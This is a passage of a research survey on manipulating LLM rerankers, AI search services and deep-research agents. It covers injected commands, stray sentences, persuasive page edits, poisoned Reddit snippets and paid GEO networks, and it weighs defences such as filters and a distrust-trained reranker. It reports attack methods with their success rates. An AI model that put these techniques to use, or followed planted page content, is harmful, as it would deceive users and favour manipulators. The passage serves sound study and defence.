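The largest gain came from a method that submitted drafts to the live ranker and kept the best ones. It had the advantage of being the only method with feedback on how its text performed under the operator's actual prompt. The gradient attacks had optimised for a different prompt, and their gains mostly did not carry over. For someone attacking a reranker, seeing how their own text ranks can therefore help more than having the model's weights. *Led to Mislead* (2026) uses observed rankings to train a language model that writes promotional sentences, and reports success against embedding models as well as rerankers.

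### Irrelevant sentences inside good answers

An attacker may not need to manipulate the ranker if the planted message is inside a passage that answers the query well. Tamber and Lin also inserted random sentences into passages that answered the query. Four small rerankers put the altered passage in the top five in 88% to 97% of cases when the sentence was at the end, and in 42% to 74% when it was at the start.

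The altered passage seldom ranked first, because the clean original was usually still in the collection and ranked above it. Attackers can avoid this by having a language model write a new answer. When GPT-4o wrote the passage and a random sentence preceded it, the rerankers ranked the passage first in 24% to 56% of cases.

When GPT-4o judged relevance, it also gave little weight to the content of the extra sentence. It gave a perfect grade to 41% of the passages that opened with a potentially hateful sentence and 63% of those that opened with a random sentence of similar length. An operator who wants to keep potentially hateful text out of the results therefore needs a separate check.

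### Newer models

Most of these tests used older models. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) used the much newer GPT-6.1 Sol, Qwen3.8 and Gemma-4 as baseline listwise rerankers. These models still received the query and passages in an ordinary text prompt. The researchers turned off all tools for GPT-6.1 Sol, so an injected command could change the order of the results but could not make the model open files or run programs.

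The finding that larger models are more vulnerable may not hold for all models. In general prompt injection tests, *Agent Against Agent* (2026) found that more capable GPT models resisted better than smaller ones, and that Claude Opus 4.5 resisted best of the nine models. Larger models may be better at following any instruction, and later training may then teach them which ones to ignore.

A model that resists commands can still be swayed by plain claims. Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026), in *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, gave Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 a fixed set of web pages and asked for a ranked list of recommendations. A separate program edited one of the pages, checked where the target business ranked and tried again, up to 20 times. The business reached first place in 62 of 124 trials, and the successful edits worked about 80% of the time when reused in new sessions.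 Statements that the business ranked first, or lists with it at the top, generally did better than commands.

The test favored the attacker, who got repeated feedback and whose page was certain to be read. The models were also writing recommendations from a handful of sources rather than reordering a shortlist. But a recommender is supposed to use claims it finds on web pages, so training it to ignore commands would not solve this problem.

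### Defences and their cost

Replacing the reranker is the simplest defence against open commands. In the tests by Yin and colleagues, using Flan-T5-XL instead of Qwen3-14B would remove nearly all the damage and lower clean nDCG@10 slightly, from 0.746 to 0.695. But the switch protects only against commands. Three of the four rerankers that Tamber and Lin fooled with stray sentences and pasted queries are also built on T5, the model family behind Flan-T5.

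Operators can also screen documents before the reranker reads them. In the shopping test by Yin and colleagues, an existing filter, Prompt Guard, caught most open commands without flagging any clean listings. It missed almost all of the invented reviews and arguments, which were the attacks that worked best. After further training on examples of all seven attacks, the filter caught nearly every attack. But when only one listing in ten carried an attack, about 29% of the listings it flagged were clean. The filter was tested on the same attack methods it was trained on, so the results do not show how it would handle a new one.

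Yu and colleagues built a filter specifically to detect persuasion. A language model scores each listing on five persuasive devices, such as attacks on named competitors and stories that lead the reader to a verdict, and the engine moves flagged listings to the bottom. The filter caught 89.6% of CORE's arguments and 96.2% of its invented reviews. It also wrongly flagged 1.2% of honest texts, which would mean 12,000 errors in a catalogue of a million honest listings. The filter reports which device triggered each flag, so a seller would have specific grounds for an appeal.

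On a smaller set of queries, Yu and colleagues compared their filter with two blunter alternatives, paraphrasing every listing and cutting every description to 500 characters.

| Defence | Successful attacks blocked | Honest listings pushed out of the top three |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase every listing | 98 of 105 | 4.0% |
| Cut every description to 500 characters | 104 of 105 | 4.5% |
| Flag persuasive listings | 104 of 105 | 0.6% |

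The persuasion filter was weaker outside shopping. On web pages, it caught only 50% of the arguments and 77% of the reviews, perhaps because an argument for an informational page sounds less like a sales pitch. It also missed most texts that added made-up statistics or claimed that a product suited every user. GPT-4o-mini wrote the attacks, ranked the products and judged the text, which may have made detection easier, although GPT-4o judged a sample about as well. Nimase and colleagues are less optimistic about such filters. Their language-model judge, set to a threshold that flagged 6% of honest descriptions, still let the strongest attack and several of the better rewrites keep most of their gains.

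Detecting stray sentences requires another detector. Tamber and Lin trained two classifiers, the better of which missed between 0.5% and 8.9% of passages with a random sentence added. The other, trained on hateful sentences, missed 12% to 26% of those passages. It also flagged 12.6% of untouched passages from a finance collection, possibly because people write more coarsely there.

Some manipulation leaves the documents unchanged. *Ranked by Position* (2026) shows that reordering the candidates given to a listwise reranker can be enough to promote an irrelevant one. Page authors rarely control that order, but the operator does, and a customer who sends candidates to a shared reranking service may too. A model designed to ignore the input order removes this weakness but ranks less accurately, by an amount that varies by subject.

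## Invented topics and paid campaigns in live AI search

In the experiments so far, the researchers controlled the collection, the ranking model or both, but someone trying to influence a public AI search service controls neither. Operators rarely disclose how these services choose the pages they cite, but anyone can publish a page, ask a question and see whether the page appears. Many firms now sell generative engine optimization (GEO), which means writing or placing content so that AI search tools cite or recommend it.

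### Ten topics that did not exist

Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, tested what an ordinary user can achieve by posting. They invented ten harmless topics, including a snack shop, a television show, a toy and a photography project, and published one post about each topic on each of three sites: the Chinese portal Sohu, the Chinese programmers' site CSDN, and YouTube. They then asked ten AI search services three questions about every topic each day for a week, collecting 2,100 answers.

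The services cited a planted post in 32.4% of these answers. Nine of the ten topics were cited at least once, each within two days of publication. The photography project was cited most often, in 58% of answers. No service cited the tenth topic, a scented storage box, apparently because they misread its name or rewrote it into something else.

The researchers also put markers in each post, in the form of invented names and exact figures, because a service can cite a page without using its content. For example, the post about a soymilk stall gave the stall's opening hours as 22:30 to 03:00 on 340 days a year. An answer that repeats those details almost certainly drew on the post, even if it doesn't cite it. Markers appeared in 28.8% of answers. Not all of them were unique, since the theme park and the photography project both had 2,874 participants and 41,680 images, but the two could still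 be distinguished by name.

An invented topic is an easy target because no other pages compete with the planted pages. Keyword search would find them as readily as embedding search would. In an index of ten million pages, a name that occurs in three has a BM25 weight of 14.9, compared with 2.3 for a word that occurs in a tenth of them. The language model also has no other source to contradict the post. The 32.4% is therefore weak evidence about semantic ranking. It mainly shows that many services quickly accept new posts from these sites and repeat their content.

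### When other pages compete

In an earlier experiment, Liu and colleagues published articles on nine sites about two invented topics, an engineering method called the Cactus Gravity Protocol and an ergonomic keyboard. They also published articles there about a topic people already wrote about, whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years. The percentages in the table cover only the answers each service gave from the day it first cited a planted article on that topic.

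| Topic | Services that cited an article | Answers with a citation | Answers with a marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented engineering method | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Invented keyboard | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| Real debate about programmers | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |

These rates exclude the days before the first citation, which makes them look high. Over the whole week, 17.5% of the 1,004 answers cited a planted article and 7.5% contained a marker.

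The keyboard and the engineering method were both invented, but the keyboard belonged to a category with many real products and reviews, which may be why fewer services cited it and its markers rarely appeared in the answers. The keyboard questions also led up to a decision to buy, unlike those about the method, so the experiment can't separate the effect of competition from the effect of the questions. Still, it was much easier to supply the content of answers on a subject nobody else had written about than to change what a service wrote about an established one.

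The researchers deleted all of the articles after 11 days, but Doubao, the assistant from TikTok's owner ByteDance, was still citing the engineering articles four days later.

### Chinese and English services

The services differed greatly, even with the engineering method. After first citing a planted article, Grok cited one in 94% of its answers and Doubao in 86%, compared with 37% for Perplexity and 35% for ChatGPT. DeepSeek never cited a planted post in this experiment or in the one with ten topics.

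An AI search system can also cite a page without using its claims. Perplexity cited the planted articles in more than a third of its answers but never repeated a marker, while Doubao repeated one in 66% of its answers. Both had selected the planted pages, so much of this difference probably comes from how they wrote their answers.

The published counts for the engineering method, added up by language, allow a rough comparison. The four English-language services cited a planted article in 54% of answers and repeated a marker in 18%. Four of the six Chinese services cited one in 75% of answers and repeated a marker in 53%, while the other two, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, never cited one. Only Chinese services cited the invented keyboard.

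These figures don't show that Chinese services are easier to influence in general. Seven of the nine publishing sites were Chinese, which gave the Chinese services more planted pages to find. Liu and colleagues also did not break down the results for the ten topics by language.

The difference in sources is clearer. When the researchers asked the services 120 ordinary questions, Grok and Google's AI search cited Reddit most often, and Perplexity cited YouTube most often. Chinese services rarely cited major English-language sites other than technical ones such as GitHub. Baijiahao, the publishing platform of the Chinese search company Baidu, supplied 20% of the citations in Baidu's assistant Wenxin and none in the other nine services. Someone who wants to reach users of both the Chinese services and the others therefore usually has to post on different sites for each.

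### Comments on pages that research agents already read

Deep-research agents run many searches for each question and write a long report from the results. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) found in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* that these searches often led back to the same few pages, even though the searches vary from run to run. This should make it easier for an attacker to predict what the agents will read than the variation suggests.

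In one test, three open-source agents received 176 questions on 11 topics, such as antivirus software, dating apps and how to cancel a cable subscription. Between 17% and 23% of the pages the agents retrieved came from eight sites where users post the content. Reddit supplied more than half of those pages for every agent, and YouTube or Facebook ranked second. One agent, OmniThink, retrieved the same YouTube video for 11 questions comparing products.

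Commercial agents differed more in how often they cited user-written pages. These pages made up 12.1% of the citations in Google's Gemini Deep Research, mostly from Reddit and YouTube, but only 0.4% in OpenAI Deep Research, or three citations in 176 reports. That suggests an operator can largely avoid such sources, although OpenAI's agent may have read pages it did not cite.

Zhang and colleagues tested an attack without posting anything online by altering search results before they reached the agent. For each topic, they picked one user-written page that came up often and added about 13 words to the short extract the search engine returned with it. In one case, the added words recommended Sol Azteca, an invented Mexican restaurant, in a result from a Reddit forum about food in Austin.

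| Agent | Runs that retrieved the altered page | Reports that cited it | Reports that named the invented product or business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 60.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 55.2% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 34.4% | 21.7% |

The paper's abstract gives a higher range, 38% to 51%, which counts only the runs that retrieved the altered page. The attack also worked when the agents read whole Reddit threads. With about 130 words added to the end of threads on up to three pages, 18% to 31% of reports named the invented product or business. The added words made up at most 4% of the text the agents retrieved.

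The attacker in this test did nothing to raise a page's rank, because Google already ranked these pages high. The attack succeeded because the agents accepted user-written sources and repeated what they found. OmniThink was more resistant, which the researchers attribute to its use of embeddings to choose which passages to keep, so ranking by meaning seems to have helped against the attack.

More plausible inventions also made it into reports more often. Among runs that retrieved the altered page, an invented roadside-assistance firm appeared in 45% to 100% of reports, depending on the agent, while an invented cryptocurrency appeared in 0% to 30%.

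A real attack would face obstacles that the simulation left out. A comment has to survive moderation and enter the search engine's index, and the engine may not choose it for the extract. The agents also ran on GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model. In a further test with 460 questions about little-studied supplements, only 10% of reports recommended an invented compound. But after a draft of the paper came out, moderators of a supplements forum on Reddit reported that they were already seeing such attempts, and they changed their rules.

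Blocking user-written sites, the obvious defence, lowered the average quality grade on Co-STORM only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. Zhang and colleagues still consider the loss of community knowledge a real drawback, and say that their measures may not capture what first-hand accounts add. Filters for unnatural text did not help, because the planted sentences were more fluent than genuine comments.

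### What GEO firms sell

Generative engine optimization (GEO) tries to get a product into an AI search answer, whereas conventional search engine optimization tries to raise a page in a list that users can inspect. Readers of the AI answer may see neither the competing pages nor a "sponsored" label. *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the industry based on GEO firms' websites and blogs. The firms question AI services repeatedly to learn which sites the services cite, then write material for likely questions and place it on those sites and the client's own.

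The paper splits this work into two parts. The first is writing text that matches likely questions about a topic as closely as possible, as measured by BM25 or embeddings. Zhong and colleagues pursued almost the same goal using gibberish and a model's weights, whereas GEO firms use readable prose. The second is writing text that leads the language model to favour the client when it processes the page. Most academic studies test only the second part.

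Paid campaigns can be cheap. Liu and colleagues found 13 providers, with advertised starting prices from $280 a year to $1,130 a month in China and from $29 to $2,500 a month in the English-language market. As a test, they paid one Chinese vendor $14 to promote an invented medical imaging method. Within 28 minutes, the vendor had published 13 posts on five sites. Within another hour, Doubao cited one of them and repeated its markers.

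The vendor used accounts that had already posted about unrelated businesses, a history that new users would have had to build. But this was a single purchase for a subject with no competing pages, so it doesn't show what a client with competitors would get.

### A network of 3,755 accounts

In *GEOHUNTER*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a similar purchase to trace a much larger operation. They paid a GEO vendor to publish two articles about a fictitious company and noted which accounts posted them. They then identified the accounts' other clients, searched for more accounts promoting those clients, and repeated the process on three Chinese platforms: Baijiahao, 360kuai and the video site Bilibili.

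The researchers counted an account as part of the network if it showed at least one sign of coordination: promoting several clients, sharing near-identical titles with another account, or posting about a client within a day of at least two other accounts. They found 3,755 such accounts and analysed 1,985, which had published 466,357 articles that the researchers classified as paid promotion.

These numbers are estimates, since only the two purchased articles are known to be paid. A human checker agreed with the classification of 89% of a sample of articles. In a sample of 72 accounts, the method correctly accepted 60 but also accepted five of the seven that the checker considered independent. It missed accounts that its searches could not reach. The evidence shows coordinated posting but does not identify who organises it, and some clients may not know how their agency promotes them.

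The customers mostly sell ordinary things, such as bicycles, cat food, cosmetics and exam courses, but some sell riskier products. Of the paid articles for clients that are not major brands, 17% were for health products and 14% were for financial services.

Few people follow these accounts (the median account on Bilibili had nine followers), so their articles depend on search engines and AI assistants to reach readers. Many accounts have names that suggest a news outlet or an expert, and repost news between promotions. They also reuse titles. One "top ten" headline about anti-wrinkle products appeared 751 times, with small variations, on 215 accounts.

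The most common format is the listicle, a ranked list of products that typically puts the client first. On the main group of Bilibili accounts, listicles rose from 16% of paid articles in 2024 to 57% in 2025, as Chinese assistants were adding web search. Half of the listicle titles from 2026 repeated a keyword from the buyer's question, compared with 13% for the same accounts' ordinary articles. GEO writers evidently still think matching keywords matters, even if the services also use embeddings.

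### How much the network changed the answers

To measure the network's reach, Tang and colleagues asked nine assistants to recommend products in nine categories where its clients compete. Network accounts had written 4.5% of the 1,580 different cited pages that the researchers could retrieve. Adding likely copies on other sites raised the share to 7.2%, and adding every page that named a client raised it to 20%, though the last figure includes genuine coverage.

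Most of the 4.5% came from Wenxin, where network accounts wrote 18% of the cited pages. For four of the nine assistants, including ChatGPT and DeepSeek, the share was zero. Wenxin relies heavily on Baijiahao, where assistants cited 13 of the 62 accounts that promoted these clients, compared with only 4 of 391 on Bilibili. Since the same network promoted the same clients on both sites, the gap probably has more to do with which sites the assistants use than with how well the text matched the question.

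In a larger set of 334 answers, the assistants named the network's client 52% of the time and the leading brand in the category 68% of the time. The clients' rate seems high for lesser-known companies, but it does not show what the campaigns achieved, because some clients also get genuine coverage and the study did not compare them with similar companies that bought no promotion. Clients with more paid articles were no more likely to appear in the answers. The study also tested ChatGPT and Gemini through developer interfaces that ran older models, so its results for them may not match what users now see.

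Some individual cases are more convincing. The network had published 1,185 articles naming one client, a bicycle brand, and many of them described the market as "one king and four queens" with the client as king. Wenxin repeated this ranking as fact in two of three answers. Google's AI Overviews, the AI summaries above its search results, also used the phrase but named a rival as king and attributed the client's title to commercial promotion.

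The network also could not hide all unfavourable information. When the researchers asked whether a stock-advice company was reliable, 19 of 25 answers mentioned that a regulator had penalised it, even though the network had published articles defending the company.

### Rules for AI answers

Search companies and regulators have started to respond. An earlier version of Google's spam policy described spam as content designed to deceive users or manipulate its systems "in order to rank highly". That wording did not clearly cover a page that tries to get into an AI answer without ranking well. The current version includes "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search".

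PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, dates the change to May 15, 2026 and notes that it applies existing rules to AI answers without adding new ones. The change covers AI Overviews and the chat-like AI Mode. Search Engine Roundtable (2026) reports that Google also warned against self-serving listicles around that time.

The policy gives Google clearer grounds to demote a site that publishes spam, but it applies only to Google Search. It also fits some cases badly, such as a single manipulative comment in a long Reddit thread, where demoting the whole site would punish thousands of people who had nothing to do with it.

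China has gone further. Its advertising law requires advertising to be recognisable to readers. In March 2026, a national consumer programme showed a GEO service getting assistants to recommend a fictitious product. The internet regulator then began a campaign against AI misuse, under which malicious GEO marketing counts as a form of data poisoning.

Either the network adapted or its customers' tastes changed. On the main Bilibili accounts, titles promising a ranking fell from 50% of paid articles in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026, while titles asking a buyer's question became more common. The number of accounts publishing paid articles each month did not fall after the broadcast. Tang and colleagues therefore recommend looking for coordinated accounts instead of particular kinds of article.

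### A reranker trained to distrust optimised pages

Li, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, try to solve the problem inside the search service. Their system, GEO Defender, targets pages that a GEO program has rewritten to be more attractive to a language model without changing the facts. Fact-checking can't detect these pages because they may contain nothing false.

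The first part is a reranker trained to place the original version of a page above the rewritten one. For a query q and a document d, the training tracks how far the new model has moved from the old one:

$$r(q,d)=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(d\mid q)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(d\mid q)}$$

π is the document's share of the total ranking probability among the candidates. If its share drops from 0.20 to 0.05, r is −1.39. Training pushes r for the rewritten page below r for both its original and another relevant page. It also penalises the model for treating those two honest pages differently, so their order stays roughly the same. The second part is a set of written guidelines for the model that writes the answer, which another model drafts by comparing successful and failed defences.

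In the test, each question came with ten pages, one of them rewritten, and the reranker passed five to the answering model. Without GEO Defender, the answer used the rewritten page as a source 50.3% of the time, averaged over five language models. GEO Defender cut this to 6.2%, and it also worked against four rewriting methods absent from its training data. It preserved most of the answers' use of the other pages and barely changed the answers' quality grades.

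The researchers also tested each part of the defence separately on GPT-5.5. With no defence, 45.5% of answers used the rewritten page. The reranker alone reduced this to 10.1%, the guidelines alone to 10.4%, and both together to 5.0%. An operator can therefore resist this kind of GEO both when ranking pages and when writing answers, although the guidelines alone also made the model use less of the honest evidence.

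A page chosen at random would be among the five passed on half the time, so the 50.3% does not measure how much the rewriting helped. The defence may also go too far, since an accurate, relevant page should sometimes appear in the answer even if its owner used software to improve the wording. Li and colleagues tested only one rewritten page at a time, and a campaign that fills most of the candidate list would leave the reranker with few honest pages to rank higher.

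That could happen more often as low-quality AI content spreads. *AI slop websites rise fivefold with GEO optimization* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026) reports figures from DoubleVerify, which measures online advertising. The number of sites filled with low-quality AI text more than quintupled between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, and their traffic quadrupled. Their monthly requests for advertisements rose from 184 million in January to 834 million in September.

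These sites earn money from advertising, so their growth does not show that AI search cites them. DoubleVerify also sells tools for avoiding such sites, so it has a reason to stress the problem. Still, the figures suggest that producing pages in bulk is now cheap enough to be profitable even when no client pays for them.

### Who gains: posters, paying firms or favoured sites?

Anyone who can post online has some power over AI search results, especially on subjects that nobody else has written about. Liu and colleagues tried to open accounts on 22 publishing sites linked to sources that AI services cite often. On 15, both opening an account and posting were easy or moderately difficult.

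Whether AI search cites an article can depend more on the site that hosts it than on its content. The researchers wrote pairs of closely matched articles about five obscure travel destinations and put one of each pair on a site that AI services often cite and the other on a site they rarely or never cite. The often-cited site produced the first citation or marker in all five pairs. The most successful of the other sites needed 20 articles before any service picked one up, and a self-hosted WordPress site still had no citations a week after publishing 40.

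The articles were so similar that semantic ranking of their text probably doesn't explain this gap. The services may give some sites less weight, or their crawlers may not have found the WordPress pages in time. In either case, people with independent websites are at a disadvantage that better writing won't fix.

Firms can buy more posts and ready-made accounts, but it is uncertain how much the extra volume helps. In a test on Sohu, the topic with one article got 24 citations and the topic with 20 articles got 128. The test used a different invented topic for each number of articles, so volume may not explain the whole difference. In the commercial network, where clients had real competitors, publishing more was not associated with more recommendations. Money seems to help most when it buys access to the right sites.

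That gives the people who run those sites considerable power. Reddit's volunteer moderators, for example, can delete a comment before any research agent reads it. A site's owner can also decide who may open an account and how often they may post, which limits whose posts can reach the answers.

Companies that own both a publishing site and an AI assistant have the most control. In the citations that Liu and colleagues collected, Wenxin took 24.4% from sites owned by Baidu, nearly 14 times those sites' share on other services. Doubao took 25.9% from ByteDance's sites, also about 14 times their share elsewhere. A company can probably index its own pages more easily than a rival's, so this need not be deliberate favouritism. Either way, Baidu sets the rules for posting on Baijiahao and also decides how much Wenxin relies on posts there.

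None of these studies compared a live service that ranks by keywords with one that ranks by meaning, so they can't show that semantic ranking made AI search easier to influence. Much of what they found could also happen in a service that used BM25 to search the same sites.

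## Google Search: from hand-built signals to learned ones

Operators rarely reveal how their live search engines rank pages, but an antitrust case has exposed part of Google's method. The US Department of Justice and a group of states sued the company in 2020, and in August 2024 a federal court in Washington ruled that it had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. The parties then argued over remedies, including whether Google should share data with rivals. Before the remedies hearing, James Allan, a computer scientist testifying for Google, spoke with two of its engineers, Pandu Nayak and Hyung-Jin Kim. Notes from the calls later became public as exhibits: the U.S. Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025) and *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025).

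The notes are summaries rather than sworn testimony, and many passages are blacked out in the public copies. Google was also arguing that rivals could use shared data to copy its work, so the engineers had a reason to stress how hard that work had been and how easily others could imitate it. Their descriptions of the ranking system are therefore better evidence than their predictions about competitors.

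### Anchors, body text and clicks

Google's traditional ranking was "in the style of Okapi BM25", according to the Nayak notes, and its engineers added other evidence to this word matching. Google calls each measurement that affects a page's rank a signal. Kim described three fundamental signals. The anchor signal uses links from other pages, the body signal uses the words on the page, and the click signal uses how long earlier searchers stayed on a page before returning to the results. Together they form the core of topicality, Google's score for how relevant a page is to a query.

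Page authors directly control only the body signal, the one closest to plain BM25. Other site owners decide whether to link to the page, and searchers decide whether to stay on it.

To turn a raw measurement into a score, engineers choose a curve. Kim's example was a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that can be written as

$$s(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-k(x-m)}}$$

where x is the measurement, m is the midpoint at which the score reaches 0.5, and k sets how steeply the curve rises. With m at 5 and k at 1, a measurement of 3 scores 0.12, one of 5 scores 0.50 and one of 8 scores 0.95. Further increases hardly matter after that, much as repeating a word soon stops helping under BM25. (These numbers are invented, since Google keeps its own secret.)

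In the extreme case, an engineer looks at the data and picks the curve's midpoint by hand. For most signals, Google fits the curve statistically to page content, clicks and the judgments of paid human raters. A "hand-crafted" signal, as Kim used the term, can therefore depend on a lot of data. Unlike a neural network, it has a simple shape that an engineer can plot and adjust.

Google also gives each page a quality score, called Q*, that is mostly independent of the query. It measures how trustworthy the page is and depends largely on the page's site, so a site with a high Q* has an advantage on many subjects at once. PageRank, Google's link-based measure, is now one of the inputs to Q*.

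Google has more than 100 raw signals and combines them into a smaller number of top-level ones. Nayak described each top-level signal as a weighted sum of logarithms:

$$S=\sum_i w_i\ln x_i$$

Here $x_i$ is a raw signal and $w_i$ is its weight. If the weight is 0.5, doubling the raw signal adds 0.35 to S, whether the signal rises from 10 to 20 or from 1,000 to 2,000, and regardless of the other signals. Google also designs its signals so that raising one always moves a page in the same direction. Engineers can therefore predict what a change will do.

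During the call, Nayak searched for "james allan umass" and opened an internal debugging window. It showed how Google had interpreted the query, such as by expanding "umass" to "University of Massachusetts". A table listed the ten results with a score for each top-level signal and a total called "Final IR" (information retrieval). Nayak could also select any two results and see which signals separated them.

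Engineers can explain a BM25 score this way, but not an embedding score. Such explanations have limits, though, because some signals only record what users did. Navboost, for example, counts how often users click each page for each query, by location and type of device, over the latest 13 months. An engineer can tell from these counts that searchers prefer one page to another, but not why.

### RankBrain, DeepRank and RankEmbed

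Google then added machine-learning models, including RankBrain, DeepRank and RankEmbed, whose outputs serve as further signals. RankEmbed is a dense retriever like the one Karpukhin and colleagues built. Nayak said it was extremely fast and good on common queries but could do poorly on rare ones.

The *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) on remedies from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia gives a more favourable account, based on testimony from the earlier trial. Nayak testified that a later version, RankEmbedBERT, was particularly helpful for rare queries. Google trained RankEmbed on search logs and human ratings, using a hundredth of the data that earlier ranking models needed, and got better results.

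RankEmbed may matter more for AI answers than for ordinary results. Nayak cited Google's FastSearch, which finds pages for the Gemini app, as proof of RankEmbed's quality. Google's AI Overviews also use FastSearch, according to *Testimony of Prof. Gregory Durrett* (Durrett, 2025), the slides of an expert for the plaintiffs. If FastSearch relies mainly on RankEmbed, as Nayak's remark suggests, the sources for these answers depend heavily on a learned ranking that nobody can read directly. Outsiders can't run RankEmbed, so it is unknown whether it shares the weaknesses that researchers found in public embedding models.

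DeepRank is built on BERT. Google found that it could break DeepRank's output into signals resembling the traditional ones, and that combining the two sets improved the results. Kim mentioned a related system, eDeepRank, meant to make the output of language models more transparent by splitting it into components, but said he knew little about the details.

This suggests that engineers can partly understand a model after training it, as academic researchers have also tried to do with models whose weights they have. But the notes don't include the share of DeepRank's output that the components explain. A component could resemble an old signal on ordinary pages but behave differently on unusual ones.

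Kim said that almost every signal apart from RankBrain and DeepRank was hand-crafted. Those exceptions leave out RankEmbed, which Nayak counted among the main signals trained with language models. The number of hand-crafted signals is also a poor measure of their influence, because one learned signal could outweigh a dozen others. An employee told colleagues in *Logging & Ranking*, an internal Google presentation, that learning from records of user behaviour was "the main mechanism behind ranking" in both the traditional and newer systems.

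The balance may already have changed. According to Nayak, by January 2025 Google was rethinking its search system from the ground up, with language models in a more prominent role.

### Repairing results by hand

Kim's reason for keeping most signals hand-crafted was that "if anything breaks Google knows what to fix". He considered this a big advantage over Bing because, he said, Microsoft used complex machine-learning systems that were hard to repair, a problem that deep learning had made worse. This is a competitor's opinion, and the Kim notes include no evidence from Microsoft.

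Hand-built signals make it easier to correct a bad ranking. Suppose a page selling a false cancer cure ranks first because thousands of sites link to it. The debugging window would show a high anchor score and a low quality score, and an engineer could reduce the influence of links on medical queries. The engineer could retrain an embedding model on new examples, but would find it harder to predict which other queries would change.

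Kim said Google can also adjust how a signal treats unusual cases after attention from the media or the public. The examples are blacked out, but Nayak described one. After reports that a Holocaust denier's page was the top result for "did the Holocaust occur", Google changed its ranking so that reliable results came first. He contrasted that query with "Michael Jordan", a name that may call for pages about several people. A question about a historical fact does not call for a mixture of true and false answers.

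Nayak did not say which signal Google changed. The case shows that Google could and did steer the results, but not that it needed hand-crafted signals to do so. Google also has components called twiddlers, which reorder results after the system has selected them. An operator could use a step like this to move a page even if nobody could understand the ranking model that ran before it. Readable signals are more useful for finding the general cause of a problem, so that engineers don't have to patch one query at a time.

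Kim's other example was the box that offers help to people whose searches suggest that they are considering suicide. Engineers put a lot of work into the curves and thresholds that determine when it appears. Few people would object to this use of Google's power, but similar controls could favour a political view or a business partner. Outsiders would find it hard to tell a repair from favouritism without knowing which adjustment Google had made and why.

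Google can influence the web itself by publishing part of its ranking rules, and it decides which parts to publish. As phones became more popular, for example, it told website developers that pages designed for mobile devices would rank higher in searches from those devices, which gave developers a reason to redesign their sites.

### Link farms, content farms and clicks

Page owners could imitate each new kind of evidence. The anchor signal measured a page's quality partly by how many other pages linked to it, which rewarded link farms, groups of pages that exist mainly to supply links. Advertisers also built large sites full of useless content to attract search traffic and show ads. Nayak said Google's engineers had to develop new signals to promote better material.

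Kim remembered content farms paying students 50 cents an article and publishing thousands of articles on each topic. This happened around the time he started Google's page quality team, 17 years before the call, to work out which sources were authoritative. Google therefore relies on Q* partly to counter manipulation. That reliance also makes things harder for honest new sites with good pages but no reputation yet. Kim said people still complain about quality and that AI has made the problem worse.

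Clicks caused a different problem. An early signal compared how often users clicked a link with how often Google showed it, but people tend to click the first result because it is first. Suppose two equally good pages each appear 1,000 times, and the one in first place gets 300 clicks while the one in second place gets 150. The signal would rate the first page twice as highly and keep it on top. A Google engineer modified the signal to compare a page's clicks with the number expected for its position. If pages in first place normally get 300 clicks and those in second place get 150, both pages have done as well as expected.

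That error arose without any dishonesty, but people can also click on a page deliberately to promote it. According to the Nayak notes, Google avoids simply predicting clicks because clicks are easy to manipulate and a poor guide to user satisfaction. It still uses them, for example in Navboost. Kim's click signal measures how long the visitor stays, which takes more effort to fake than a quick click.

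Behaviour is hard to interpret even when users are honest. The speaker in Google's presentation gave the example of someone who clicks three results. Probably none of them was good, because satisfied users tend to stop. Google employees had worked on such problems for more than 15 years.

RankBrain, DeepRank and RankEmbed also learn from these records. Someone who could fake enough user behaviour might therefore influence the learned models as well as the click counts. This would be a form of training-data poisoning that requires no access to Google's computers. It would be difficult for common queries, which have a huge number of genuine searches, and perhaps easier for rare ones. Neither engineer is on record as describing a successful case.

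### A leak without the curves

The debugging window was an internal tool, so Google's engineers could understand its ranking while keeping it secret from everyone else. In 2024, leaked internal documents revealed the names of some ranking components. Kim said the documents left out the specific curves and thresholds and lacked the detail needed to reconstruct the signals.

The missing numbers matter to a page owner. In the sigmoid example, raising a measurement from 3 to 5 adds 0.38 to the score, while raising it from 8 to 10 adds only 0.04. Someone who knows that Google counts links, but not where the curve flattens, can't tell whether getting more links is worth the effort.

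The lawsuit gave outsiders explanations of some of the names. After the remedies ruling, Search Engine Roundtable (2025) collected passages about spam scores, PageRank and RankEmbed for search marketers. It warned that Google might no longer use everything in the documents and that some of the statements came from people outside the company. Marketers now have a better list of what may matter, but they still can't recompute a page's score.

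### Can rivals copy a ranking from its results?

Nayak said that a rival could use "hundreds of query/result combinations" to approximate certain Google signals, then train a model on the approximations and begin to recreate Google's search engine. Kim made a similar argument about user data. He said that finding the right curve takes years of work, but a competitor who saw the queries, pages and clicks could easily work out what Google had found.

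For a single curve, this is plausible. The sigmoid above has two unknowns, and rearranging it gives

$$\ln\frac{s}{1-s}=k(x-m)$$

A score of 0.12 at x = 3 makes the left side about −2, and a score of 0.95 at x = 8 makes it about 3. The line through those two points has a slope of 1 and crosses zero at x = 5, which recovers k and m.

The real task is much harder because a results page shows the order of the pages but not their scores, and more than 100 raw signals may have contributed to that order. Nayak's claim covers only "certain" signals, and the notes contain no experiment to support it. Still, training one model on another's outputs, called distillation, is a standard method, and Wei and colleagues trained a useful stand-in for a small retriever from its top-ten lists alone. A partial copy of Google's ranking is therefore credible, but there is no evidence that a few hundred examples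 would reproduce the search engine.

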